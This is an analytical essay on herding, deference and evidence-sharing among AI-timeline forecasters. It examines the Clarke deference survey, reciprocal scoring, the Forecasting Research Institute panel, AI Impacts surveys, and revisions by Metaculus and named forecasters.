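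In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a news item, and compared each model's change in forecast with the change in the Metaculus community forecast. The models generally moved too little. Yuan and colleagues say that the models often got the direction right, but when the models gave probabilities before and after the news, they matched the community's direction (up, down or no change) only 21–35% of the time. When they only had to name the direction, the two larger reasoning models matched it 47% and 49% of the time. Those two did worse when given the whole sequence of earlier news.

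The method may explain part of this failure. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't make a change of three percentage points, while the community could. The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and far larger ones exist.

The larger problem for judging a panel is that Yuan and colleagues treat the community's move as correct, arguing that the crowd's shifts reliably reflect rational revision. If Metaculus users herd or overreact, a model that updated perfectly would score poorly for not doing the same. The study shows how closely small models imitate a crowd, so it can't establish that a model's move is a good standard for judging a crowd.

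Better models might do better. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in superforecasters, quotes FRI's claim that several AI models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but objects that the human forecasts in that comparison all date from 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still lead individual bots on Metaculus's own benchmark. It also cautions against claims of parity based on questions that had already resolved, because information about the answers can leak into the test. These comparisons all measure accuracy, though, and a model that is accurate on average can still respond badly to a particular piece of news.

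A model is also not entirely free of other people's influence. Its training text includes arguments about AI by many of the same experts, and news articles about a release often quote their reactions. Researchers could limit this influence by giving the model only the company's technical report and the test results. They would also need to show that the model's past revisions were about the right size, using the regression of errors on revisions for questions that resolved after its training ended. Without that check, a difference between the model and the panel could equally be the model's mistake.

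## How AI forecasters depend on one another

People who forecast AI read one another's essays and comment on one another's drafts, so they can influence each other even if a survey's organisers hide the consensus. Some surveys also reward them for predicting what other forecasters will say. These conditions make herding possible but don't show that it has happened, since forecasters may instead be learning from one another.

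### Deference to a few sources

Deferring to someone means moving towards her forecast because she holds it, not because of her arguments. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who forecast when AI will reach some advanced level, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), had worked out a view of their own. If the rest don't say where their forecasts came from, listeners will treat those forecasts as independent, when they may all come from the same ten or so people. Clarke worried that forecasters would become overconfident, and that people who talk to one another a lot would settle on similar dates without good reason.

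If forecasters defer to some sources more than others, the average of their forecasts can be less reliable than an equally weighted average of the sources. Suppose 40% of forecasters repeat one person's forecast, 20% repeat a second person's, and 5% repeat each of eight others. If the ten sources are independent and equally reliable, the average of all these forecasts is only as reliable as an equally weighted average of about 4.5 sources (1/(0.4² + 0.2² + 8 × 0.05²) ≈ 4.5). Surveying more forecasters who repeat the same sources in the same proportions wouldn't raise that number.

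A reader of Clarke's essay reported that, in about 2018, more than a dozen people said AI would soon reach a certain capability, mostly because smart people they trusted thought so. The reader questioned a couple of them and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. Together, the forecasts may have provided little more evidence than a single forecast, but people weren't necessarily wrong to repeat his.

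Clarke then surveyed 91 users of two online forums in October 2022, asking them to rank the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. The two most common answers, each at least twice as common as the third, were the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose "biological anchors" model estimates timelines from the computing power of the human brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, well-known writers on AI risk, came next. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because they thought the three relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so even the most popular sources were not fully independent.

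The survey supports Clarke's suspicion that a few people have a lot of influence, but many respondents said they relied on their own view. They may have overreported this, since people on these forums like to have views of their own. Anyone could take part, so the respondents probably didn't represent the forums' users, let alone professional forecasters. Respondents also ranked their influences without saying how much weight they gave each one, so someone who named Cotra first might have moved one year towards her forecast or twenty.

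Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, but the pattern of deference has changed. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily to engineers at METR and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, because they understand the main arguments as well as she does and have more experience with the latest AI systems. Anyone who still defers to her is therefore partly deferring to them, perhaps without knowing it.

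Forecasters who defer to Cotra may be learning from her rather than herding. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that she came third out of 413 participants in a contest to forecast AI developments, but success on short-range questions may not carry over to forecasts for 2040.

Forecasters who discuss their work don't always agree. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Cotra and Kokotajlo, among others, for comments or discussion. Kokotajlo is known for expecting advanced AI soon, but the piece gives only about a 6% chance to the AI company Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027.

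### Deference that is hard to see

Forecasters may defer without noticing. Another reader of Clarke's essay gave the example of someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away for various technical reasons. She may think she is weighing the reasons when she is mostly trusting the speaker, who may also have left out the counterarguments. Someone replied in the same discussion that accepting an argument on its merits isn't deference. By that standard, a panel could adopt one essay's argument without herding, but any mistake in that argument would still affect every member's forecast.

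Some people move away from forecasters they distrust. One reader suggested that when Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, says it can't lead to AGI, some people in AI safety may respond by expecting AGI sooner. If half a panel follows a famous forecaster and the other half moves away from her, the average social weight κ could be close to zero even though she influences everyone.

In another proposed test, researchers ask people for a probability, show them someone else's and ask again. A response was to count as correct if it matched the product of the two odds. Someone at 20% who sees a forecast of 40% should then drop to 14%, because this rule treats any forecast below 50% as evidence against the event. That is right if both people started at 50% and have independent evidence. If they both started at 10%, their independent evidence raised both forecasts, and together it justifies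 60%. If they read the same report and differed only because of noise, something like 30% would be reasonable. Researchers therefore can't call a response herding until they know where the forecasters started and how much evidence they share.

### Forecasts with and without deference

As a remedy, Clarke suggested that people say whom they defer to and how. For example, someone might explain that she thought for half an hour, put her own numbers into Cotra's model, and got a median of 2030.

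Some forecasters separate the view they would hold on their own from the view they hold after considering other people's. In a 2026 debate about AI timelines, one forecaster put about 25% on AI fully automating AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The forecaster mostly left deference to others out of these numbers to avoid setting off a cascade. Including it would have made the range a bit wider and the median somewhat later. The forecaster found it hard to separate the two views completely because both had formed in conversations with many people.

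A panel could ask each member for two forecasts, one made without deferring to anyone and a final one. Suppose 40 members would say 20% on average without deferring, but each gives half the weight to the same well-known colleague, who says 60%. Their final forecasts average 40%, and half the weight in that average comes from one person. If the organisers average the forecasts made without deference, including hers, they get 21%. They can then decide how much extra weight to give her.

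The two numbers would also be useful after a salient event. If forecasts without deference rise by 0.4 in log-odds and final forecasts rise by 0.8, members are reporting that half of their movement came from other people. This is an easier alternative to the visible and hidden arms, but it relies on members knowing what they would have thought on their own.

Others in the 2026 debate argued that when experts keep disagreeing, everyone should accept a broad range of dates, perhaps by mixing several experts' distributions. If a whole panel did this, its members' medians would be almost identical, but their ranges would still show how unsure they were.

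### Rewards for predicting other people

Organisers can't score a forecast for 2050 in time to reward anyone for it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore propose testing forecasters partly on how well they predict one another's judgements. One such method is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say about the same question. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might work. If every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the natural way to match them is to be accurate too.

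Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions with known outcomes. Forecasters randomly assigned to predict other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, the first group was slightly but not significantly less accurate than the second, and put in as much time and research. The review also notes that the first group had to predict the answers of a separate group of superforecasters, so the experiment didn't test what happens when forecasters predict one another's answers.

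The difference matters for anyone with private evidence. Take the earlier expert whose private evidence points to 2040 and whose public evidence, which is equally reliable, points to 2030. Her best estimate of the true date is 2035, so she expects other people's private evidence to average 2035 as well. If they aim for accuracy, they will go halfway between that and 2030, and she should predict 2032.5. Each further layer of prediction halves the weight on her private evidence again:

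| What she has to predict | Weight on her private evidence | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| The true date | 1/2 | 2035 |
| The average forecast of people who aim for the true date | 1/4 | 2032.5 |
| The average forecast of people who are predicting those people | 1/8 | 2031.25 |
| The average forecast of people who are all predicting one another | 0 | 2030 |

The experiment corresponds to the second row, and full reciprocal scoring to the last. The loss is small if forecasters have much the same information, but a member who has tested an unreleased model would have no reason to reveal what she found. Karger and colleagues' second study was closer to the last row because two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's forecasts of how policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that wasn't adopted, so that study couldn't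 check accuracy in the same way.

These rewards could exaggerate the response to a salient event. A member who considers a model release unimportant, but expects her colleagues to be impressed, has an incentive to raise her forecast if the organisers reward her for matching them. Hiding the consensus wouldn't prevent this, because she is responding to what she expects the others to say. Even in the hidden arm, her forecast would look like a response to the release itself.

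### The panel's scenario question

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a question of this kind in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has over 300 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel's members would, in December 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

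*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported that experts saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that nobody had asked the experts for a probability. The organisers accepted this and changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario.

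The two numbers can be far apart. If p is a member's probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel she expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b is the share she expects to choose it otherwise, her best answer under squared-error scoring is

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

An answer of 23% is therefore consistent with very different beliefs:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid (a) | Share choosing it otherwise (b) | Implied probability of rapid progress (p) |
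|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

An event could change the answers without changing anyone's view of AI progress. Suppose a company releases an impressive model. A member in the second row keeps her own probability at 16%, but now thinks that 20% of her colleagues, instead of 10%, would call progress rapid even if it wasn't. Her answer should rise from 23% to 31%.

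The organisers chose their wording because they wanted a question they could score in 2030, when people may still disagree about which scenario came true. They also thought it useful to separate a stubborn member's own opinion from what she expects of her colleagues. But a single number can't separate the two, because a high answer may mean that she expects rapid progress or that she expects her colleagues to be easily impressed. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, so the 23% probably mixes answers to different questions. The organisers said the problem had no large effect on their results, which seems fair for one question out of 18.

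The survey designers could keep the question and add two more, one asking for the probability of each scenario and one asking what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later survey in which panel members forecast when a rapid scenario would arrive. That question needs the same care, because a member may expect rapid progress to happen on one date and the panel to agree that it has happened on another.

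### How independent the methods are

Dependence also affects how much confidence to take from different forecasting methods that agree. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, looked at expert surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power. All three have moved towards earlier dates for AGI or something like it:

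- AI researchers' median date went from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey.
- The Metaculus median went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.
- Cotra's model gave a median of about 2050 in 2020, and analyses that put newer data into such models give about 2030.

Sarma and colleagues write that the "consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". How much it does so depends on how independent the methods are. Suppose each method is twice as likely to shift towards earlier dates if AGI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't, and a reader starts with a 20% probability that it will. Three independent shifts multiply her odds by eight, raising her probability to 67%. If two of the methods only follow the third, her odds double and her probability should rise only to 33%.

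It is reasonable to think these forecasts are partly independent. The surveys cover many AI researchers, most of whom have probably never used Metaculus, and a model's output depends on inputs that its users can check, such as hardware costs. The organisers of Clarke's survey were surprised by how seldom respondents named Metaculus or the surveys of AI researchers, so forum users at least weren't simply copying those numbers. The methods' forecasts also still differ by more than a decade, although part of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI.

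Sarma and colleagues themselves give some reasons to doubt that AI forecasts are independent. They say that the field has few independent models, that single teams or individuals usually produce the influential ones, and that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. Even so, they rate the shift as highly robust on a scale meant to reflect independence. They also say that an "independent" European assessment agrees with them, but RAND published both that assessment and their paper, and the assessment reviewed the same evidence. Language models wrote most of the paper's first draft, with human direction and fact-checking, and those models were presumably trained on many of the same forecasts.

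Even forecasters who never read one another have watched the same AI systems improve. This shared evidence may fully justify the move towards earlier dates, but counting it again for each forecasting method would overstate its weight.

Correcting an error in an influential model can show how much forecasters depend on it. Suppose a correction moves the model's median date back by five years. Forecasters who relied on the model should move their dates back too, while those who worked independently should barely move theirs. If the Metaculus median moved back by two years after the correction, with no other news to explain it, that would suggest Metaculus forecasters had given the model about 40% of the weight in their forecasts.

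## How AI forecasts moved after prominent events

No published study seems to have compared changes in forecasts about AI on affected and unaffected questions. The closest is Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which tested for chatbot influence on 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. He treated the launch only as the date when forecasters gained easy access to chatbots. He also sorted Metaculus questions by topic to compare forecasting errors, but didn't check whether technology forecasts moved more than geopolitical ones. Someone with the same records could make that comparison, although many technology questions have little to do with chatbots.

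Other researchers have repeated surveys or tracked forecasts for their own purposes. Their data show how far opinions moved, and sometimes on which questions they moved most, but cannot rule out most of the four possible causes: shared evidence, learning from others, herding and overreaction to salient events.

### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the surveys of summer 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and October 2023, after it. Both asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2060 in the first survey and by 2047 in the second.

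In the six years before that, the date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, even though OpenAI had released GPT-3, a much-discussed forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2020. The jump in 2023 therefore looks unusual. But in the same fifteen months as ChatGPT's release, OpenAI also released GPT-4, many people signed two open letters about AI safety, and several governments made their first serious attempts to regulate AI.

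The dates are less exact than they look. AI Impacts originally gave the 2022 date as 2059 in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to make several judgement calls when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. The wording of the question matters much more. In 2023, a random half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance would reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half gave the chance for fixed numbers of years, and their answers implied 34 years. Wording alone doesn't explain the change from 2022, because even 34 years is below that year's combined figure of 37.

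Grace and colleagues had 738 respondents from two conferences in 2022 and 2,778 from six venues in 2023. They did not follow the same people from one survey to the next, so we can't tell whether any particular researcher changed her mind. The change in venues explains very little of the 13-year shift, because in 2023 the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence from old and new venues differed by only about a quarter of a year. Other differences between the samples could have moved the date slightly. For example, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than the rest. If their share of the sample had risen by ten percentage points, the average date would have moved about one year earlier.

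So AI researchers as a group probably did change their views, but all four causes remain possible. They had all seen the same new systems. They had also seen their colleagues' opinions, since an open letter makes these public and the survey invitations linked to earlier surveys, where anyone could look up the previous date. Many may also have been thinking about the question properly for the first time, as only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when such AI would arrive. Like the natural disasters in Baker and colleagues' study, ChatGPT may have prompted inattentive forecasters to catch up on years of older news.

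### Language tasks and physical tasks

The surveys also asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, which allows a rough comparison between affected and unaffected forecasts. ChatGPT was strong evidence about writing, translation and programming, but much weaker evidence about whether a robot could fold laundry. Grace and colleagues give the change in the average forecast for each task, among respondents who gave the number of years until AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do it. The averages exclude the most extreme answers, and a positive number means that respondents in 2023 expected a shorter wait than those in 2022.

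| Task | Type | Fall in expected wait (years) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a best-selling novel or story | Language | 6.1 | 2.4 to 9.7 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | Language | 5.0 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | Language | 2.7 | −2.3 to 7.6 |
| Translate a newly discovered language | Language | 2.5 | −0.7 to 5.7 |
| Write simple Python programs | Coding | 2.5 | −0.7 to 5.7 |
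| Answer open-ended factual questions using the web | Language | 2.3 | 0.2 to 4.3 |
| Answer simple factual questions using the web | Language | 1.6 | −1.1 to 4.3 |
| Write a good school history essay | Language | 1.2 | −0.2 to 2.7 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two robot legs | Physical | 3.5 | 0.3 to 6.8 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | Physical | 0.7 | −3.4 to 4.7 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from instructions | Physical | −0.4 | −2.6 to 1.7 |

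The expected wait fell by an average of 3.0 years for the eight language and coding tasks and 1.3 years for the three physical ones. About a year of each fall comes from the time that passed between the surveys, because a researcher who keeps predicting the same date reports a shorter wait each year. The predicted dates therefore moved about two years earlier for language and coding tasks and hardly at all for physical ones.

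We would expect this pattern if researchers were responding to what ChatGPT could do, but the evidence for it is weak. If each task counts as one observation, the difference of 1.7 years has a standard error of about 1.3 years. Of the 165 ways to label three of the eleven tasks "physical", 16 (about 10%) give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

The difference also depends on how the tasks are grouped, so anyone who chooses the grouping after seeing the results can change it. Adding five tasks that involve speech or explanation, such as transcribing noisy recordings and providing telephone banking, reduces the difference to 1.4 years. Leaving out the running race increases it to 2.9. It isn't obvious why a chatbot should lead experts to expect a robot to win a street race sooner, so the change in that forecast may reflect general optimism, news about robots, or chance.

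Measuring the change in years also understates the response on near-term tasks. ChatGPT was most directly relevant to tasks such as the history essay, yet the forecast for that essay fell the least of the eight. Researchers already expected AI to write such essays soon, and a task forecast to be three years away can't move more than three years closer.

Measuring changes in years can also exaggerate the response for distant milestones. The expected wait fell by about 35% both for high-level machine intelligence, from 37 years to 24, and for the point when every occupation would be fully automatable, from 142 years to 93. Yet the first date moved by 13 years and the second by 48, from 2164 to 2116. Similarly, the wait for AI to automate the job of AI researcher fell by 22 years, while the wait for truck drivers did not fall. This is weaker evidence of a contrast between mental and physical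 work than it appears, because respondents also expected AI researchers' jobs to take much longer to automate. Anyone who repeats this comparison should calculate the changes in proportion to the original wait as well as in years.

A clear difference in how forecasts moved for language and physical tasks would mainly count against the idea that a general mood, spread equally over all tasks, explains the whole change in forecasts. The social weight κ would still be unknown, and forecasters might still have overreacted to a vivid conversation with ChatGPT.

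### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the date for high-level machine intelligence had moved another five years, to 2042, and the date for automating every occupation had moved to 2098.

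The forecast date kept moving earlier after the 2023 survey, which is modest evidence that its respondents had not briefly overreacted to ChatGPT. If they had, the date might have moved later as the novelty wore off. The evidence is only modest because newer models could have renewed the excitement, or AI could have progressed faster than researchers expected. It also doesn't show whether respondents had overreacted in a lasting way.

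AI Impacts again drew a new sample, this time inviting people who had published in 2023. About 10% responded, compared with 15% in the previous survey. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample. If company researchers expect advanced AI sooner than academics do, the true change among all AI researchers may have been larger.

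Portfolio also reports a change in respondents' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the average rose only from about 16% to 18%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a small share of respondents change their answers. Saying that researchers' fears doubled would therefore exaggerate the change.

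### One repeated question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Unlike AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It asked them in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered using the "Technological Richter Scale", devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each member assigned probabilities to the levels, from which an expected level can be calculated.

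| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys, so changes in membership don't explain the increases. Of these, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, these shares would imply a typical individual change of about 0.9 levels, several times the average change. Much of that must come from noise or private reasons, because shared news would move people in opposite directions only if they interpreted it differently.

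With more than 200 people, though, a change of 0.2 in the average would be unlikely to arise from individual noise alone. The experts and superforecasters really do seem to have raised their expectations. A single repeated question can't show why, for several reasons:

- Nine months passed, with many model releases and much other news, so the change can't be traced to any one event.
- The institute reports no unaffected question that it asked at the same two times. The members might have become more impressed by technology in general, and would then have given higher levels for biotechnology too.
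- All members could read the results of the first survey, so there was no hidden arm.
- Nobody knows how much the events of those nine months should have changed a forecast for 2040.

The public's forecasts hardly changed, but the public is a doubtful comparison group for the experts. It probably pays less attention to AI, so the parallel trends assumption may not hold. The small change could mean that people missed the news, or that they heard it and weren't persuaded.

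The superforecasters started below the experts and moved towards them, cutting the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. This looks like conformity, but it would also happen if the superforecasters had been slower to appreciate AI progress and then saw the same evidence. The panel's members could have been too cautious at first. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Someone who had made that forecast would have had good reason to raise their expectations of AI generally, without looking at anyone else's. But one benchmark is not enough to establish how far to raise them, and an error about programming problems doesn't translate easily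 into levels of social impact in 2040.

All four causes therefore remain possible for the panel too. The matched data do rule out turnover in the panel, which can't be ruled out for respondents to the AI Impacts surveys.

### A new METR result during the survey

The second survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked members to forecast the best result by the end of 2026 on the "80% time horizon" that METR measures. This is the length of software task, in the time a human expert would need, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

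Researchers could therefore compare members who answered before 8 May with those who answered that day or later, as in the unexpected-event surveys that Muñoz and colleagues describe. They would need the date and time of each response, and evidence that late respondents resembled early ones.

They would also need to know who had heard the news, and this question offers an unusually good way to check. The best result had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, so the year-end best can't be lower unless METR issues a correction. A late respondent who forecast 2.5 hours almost certainly hadn't seen the update.

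Some other questions in the same survey could serve as unaffected questions. For example, members also said whether AI would make people better or worse at forming meaningful relationships, and a time horizon on software tasks is hardly evidence about that. The question about when AGI will arrive is harder to classify. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. That suggests the two kinds of forecast are linked, but a forecaster can believe in fast benchmark progress and still expect AGI to take decades.

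For the question about 2040, the researchers could compare how early and late respondents' forecasts changed since summer 2025, which would remove any lasting differences between the two groups. But they probably wouldn't learn much. The last four days made up about 18% of the survey period, and if 18% of the 264 matched members answered then, the late group would have only 48 people. With a typical individual change of 0.9, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of nearly 0.3, more than the experts' total change over nine months. Only the questions about METR's own measurements had much chance of revealing a response.

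A clear difference on those questions would be good evidence that members had responded to the new result or to comments about it. It would not show whether they had responded by the right amount, except for those who answered below 3.1 hours. Members could also have read other people's reactions in those three days, so learning from others and herding would remain possible explanations.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

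The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides a cleaner baseline for studying ChatGPT's effect on forecasts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part and that they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT 30 days later, so the final forecasts can't have responded to it, and there was little time for other AI news in between.

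The tournament's follow-up survey began before ChatGPT's launch and ended after it. If both surveys asked the same question, the organisers can compare each person's final tournament forecast with her follow-up answer. They can also compare people who answered the follow-up before the launch with people who answered after it, using the October tournament forecasts to check whether the two groups already differed. If the later respondents' forecasts on an AI question were 5 percentage points higher than the earlier respondents' in both October and the follow-up, ChatGPT would not be needed to explain the difference.

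The tournament also covered subjects such as nuclear war. If the same people answered follow-up questions on those subjects too, it allows a better comparison of affected and unaffected subjects than the AI panel's single repeated question does.

The tournament complicates any such comparison. For four months, it rewarded participants for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. One expert later recalled persuading quite a few others to take AI risk more seriously, although overall opinion changed little. Most of that influence ended with the tournament. Suppose a participant privately believed 5%, moved to 10% during the discussions, and would have drifted back to 7% afterward. If ChatGPT raised her forecast by 3 points over the same period, she would report 10% again and seem not to have responded to it. Comparing early and late respondents to the follow-up would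 help, because the discussions had ended for both groups.

Tournament answers from before and after ChatGPT's release could therefore separate its effect from that of slower trends better than the AI Impacts surveys can. They still wouldn't show how much of the effect was justified and how much came from other people's influence, since participants could read what others wrote about ChatGPT in December.

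### Two Metaculus questions that moved apart

Metaculus has long-running questions about when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI and the first general AI system, a more demanding milestone. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the community's median date moved later for weakly general AI and earlier for the general AI system.

If one wave of excitement about AI had been the main influence, both dates should have moved earlier. They moved in opposite directions, which is some evidence against a large general shift, although a smaller one could have affected both questions.

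The passage of time may explain part of the difference. When a milestone hasn't happened, forecasters have to rule out the dates that have passed. Suppose a forecaster gave a milestone a 20% chance of happening between November and July. If it hasn't happened by July and she has learned nothing else, her new median is her old 60th percentile. If she had given it only a 2% chance, her new median would be her old 51st percentile, which is hardly a change. The median date for the nearer milestone can therefore slip by many months while the date for the more distant one barely moves. Good news about AI then has to offset that slippage for the nearer milestone but not for the more distant one.

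Forecasters might also have learned different things about the two questions. Each question has detailed conditions, and a forecaster may believe that AI is advancing quickly but that nobody will soon run the exact tests the weaker milestone requires. The two groups of forecasters also aren't identical, and the membership of each can change over time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) gives these membership changes as a reason to follow individual forecasters instead.

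The medians don't rule out any of the four causes. They cover eight months with many events, and users can see the community forecast while making their own. To narrow down the causes, a researcher would need individual forecasts from people who answered both questions at both times, and a set of questions on other subjects.

### Named forecasters

Following the same individuals over time avoids the problem of changing membership. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* collects forecasts from well-known people who had given at least two specific dates with some indication of their uncertainty. It rounds the time of each forecast to one of four points: 2023 or earlier, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. Most of the people moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025 several moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford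 and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. Only one, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

The author warns that these people define AGI differently, that some changed their own definition between forecasts, and that many of the uncertainty ranges are guesses. Still, definitions alone can't easily explain why the forecasts changed direction together in both 2025 and 2026. The forecasters had seen the same AI systems, but they also knew one another's views. The author also revised their own forecast, and explains that seeing others' revisions was one reason. This influence could be learning or herding, depending on how much the other forecasters knew that the author didn't.

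The forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, are the best documented. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. It made four announcements in less than a year:

| Date | Change in forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model puts the full automation of coding 3–5 years later than the old one did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount |
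| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All six authors expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down |

In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project attributes a significant part of the first change to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could fully automate coding. The change was not a response to any event, but in a chart this kind of correction looks the same as a response to news. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the change in April. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added forecasts based on how much AI was speeding up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. They said their evidence had improved more than their dates had changed.

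The change in November followed a single event, METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called an acceleration of this size very unexpected. Even Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

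The estimate was directly relevant to the assumption that had pushed their dates back in December, so it makes sense that it would bring them forward again. Shared evidence is therefore a more convincing explanation here than it would be after a general demonstration of a new chatbot. But METR's staff had estimated an uncertain quantity and guessed its cause, so a forecaster who accepts their numbers is also learning from their judgement. The six authors also work together and use a common model, so their agreement can't count as six separate readings of METR's evidence.

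A change of a year or two is not alone a sign of overreaction. Suppose Kokotajlo's uncertainty in April had a standard deviation of five years, or a variance of 25. A move of a year and a half adds 2.25 to his total squared movement. By the test for dates described earlier, he could move back and forth by that amount several times before his revisions looked excessive.

Forecasters' own comments suggest that part of the movement is noise. In a discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After thinking more carefully, with no event in between, he decided that he was close to Lifland on two milestones, and remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection. If he had given these two answers in surveys before and after a model release, a researcher could easily have mistaken the difference for a response to the release.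 He also described his views relative to those of two colleagues, which forecasters may do even when they reached their views independently.

### Selective reporting

Published revisions are a biased sample of what forecasters think, because people who haven't changed their minds seldom write about it. Suppose thirty forecasters reconsider their dates after a model release, and ten move earlier, ten move later and ten don't move. If eight of those who moved earlier announce it but only two of those who moved later do, readers see a consensus for earlier dates that doesn't exist. Everyone who publicly changed their date in early 2026 moved in the same direction. This kind of selection may have contributed, but it probably can't explain the whole pattern.

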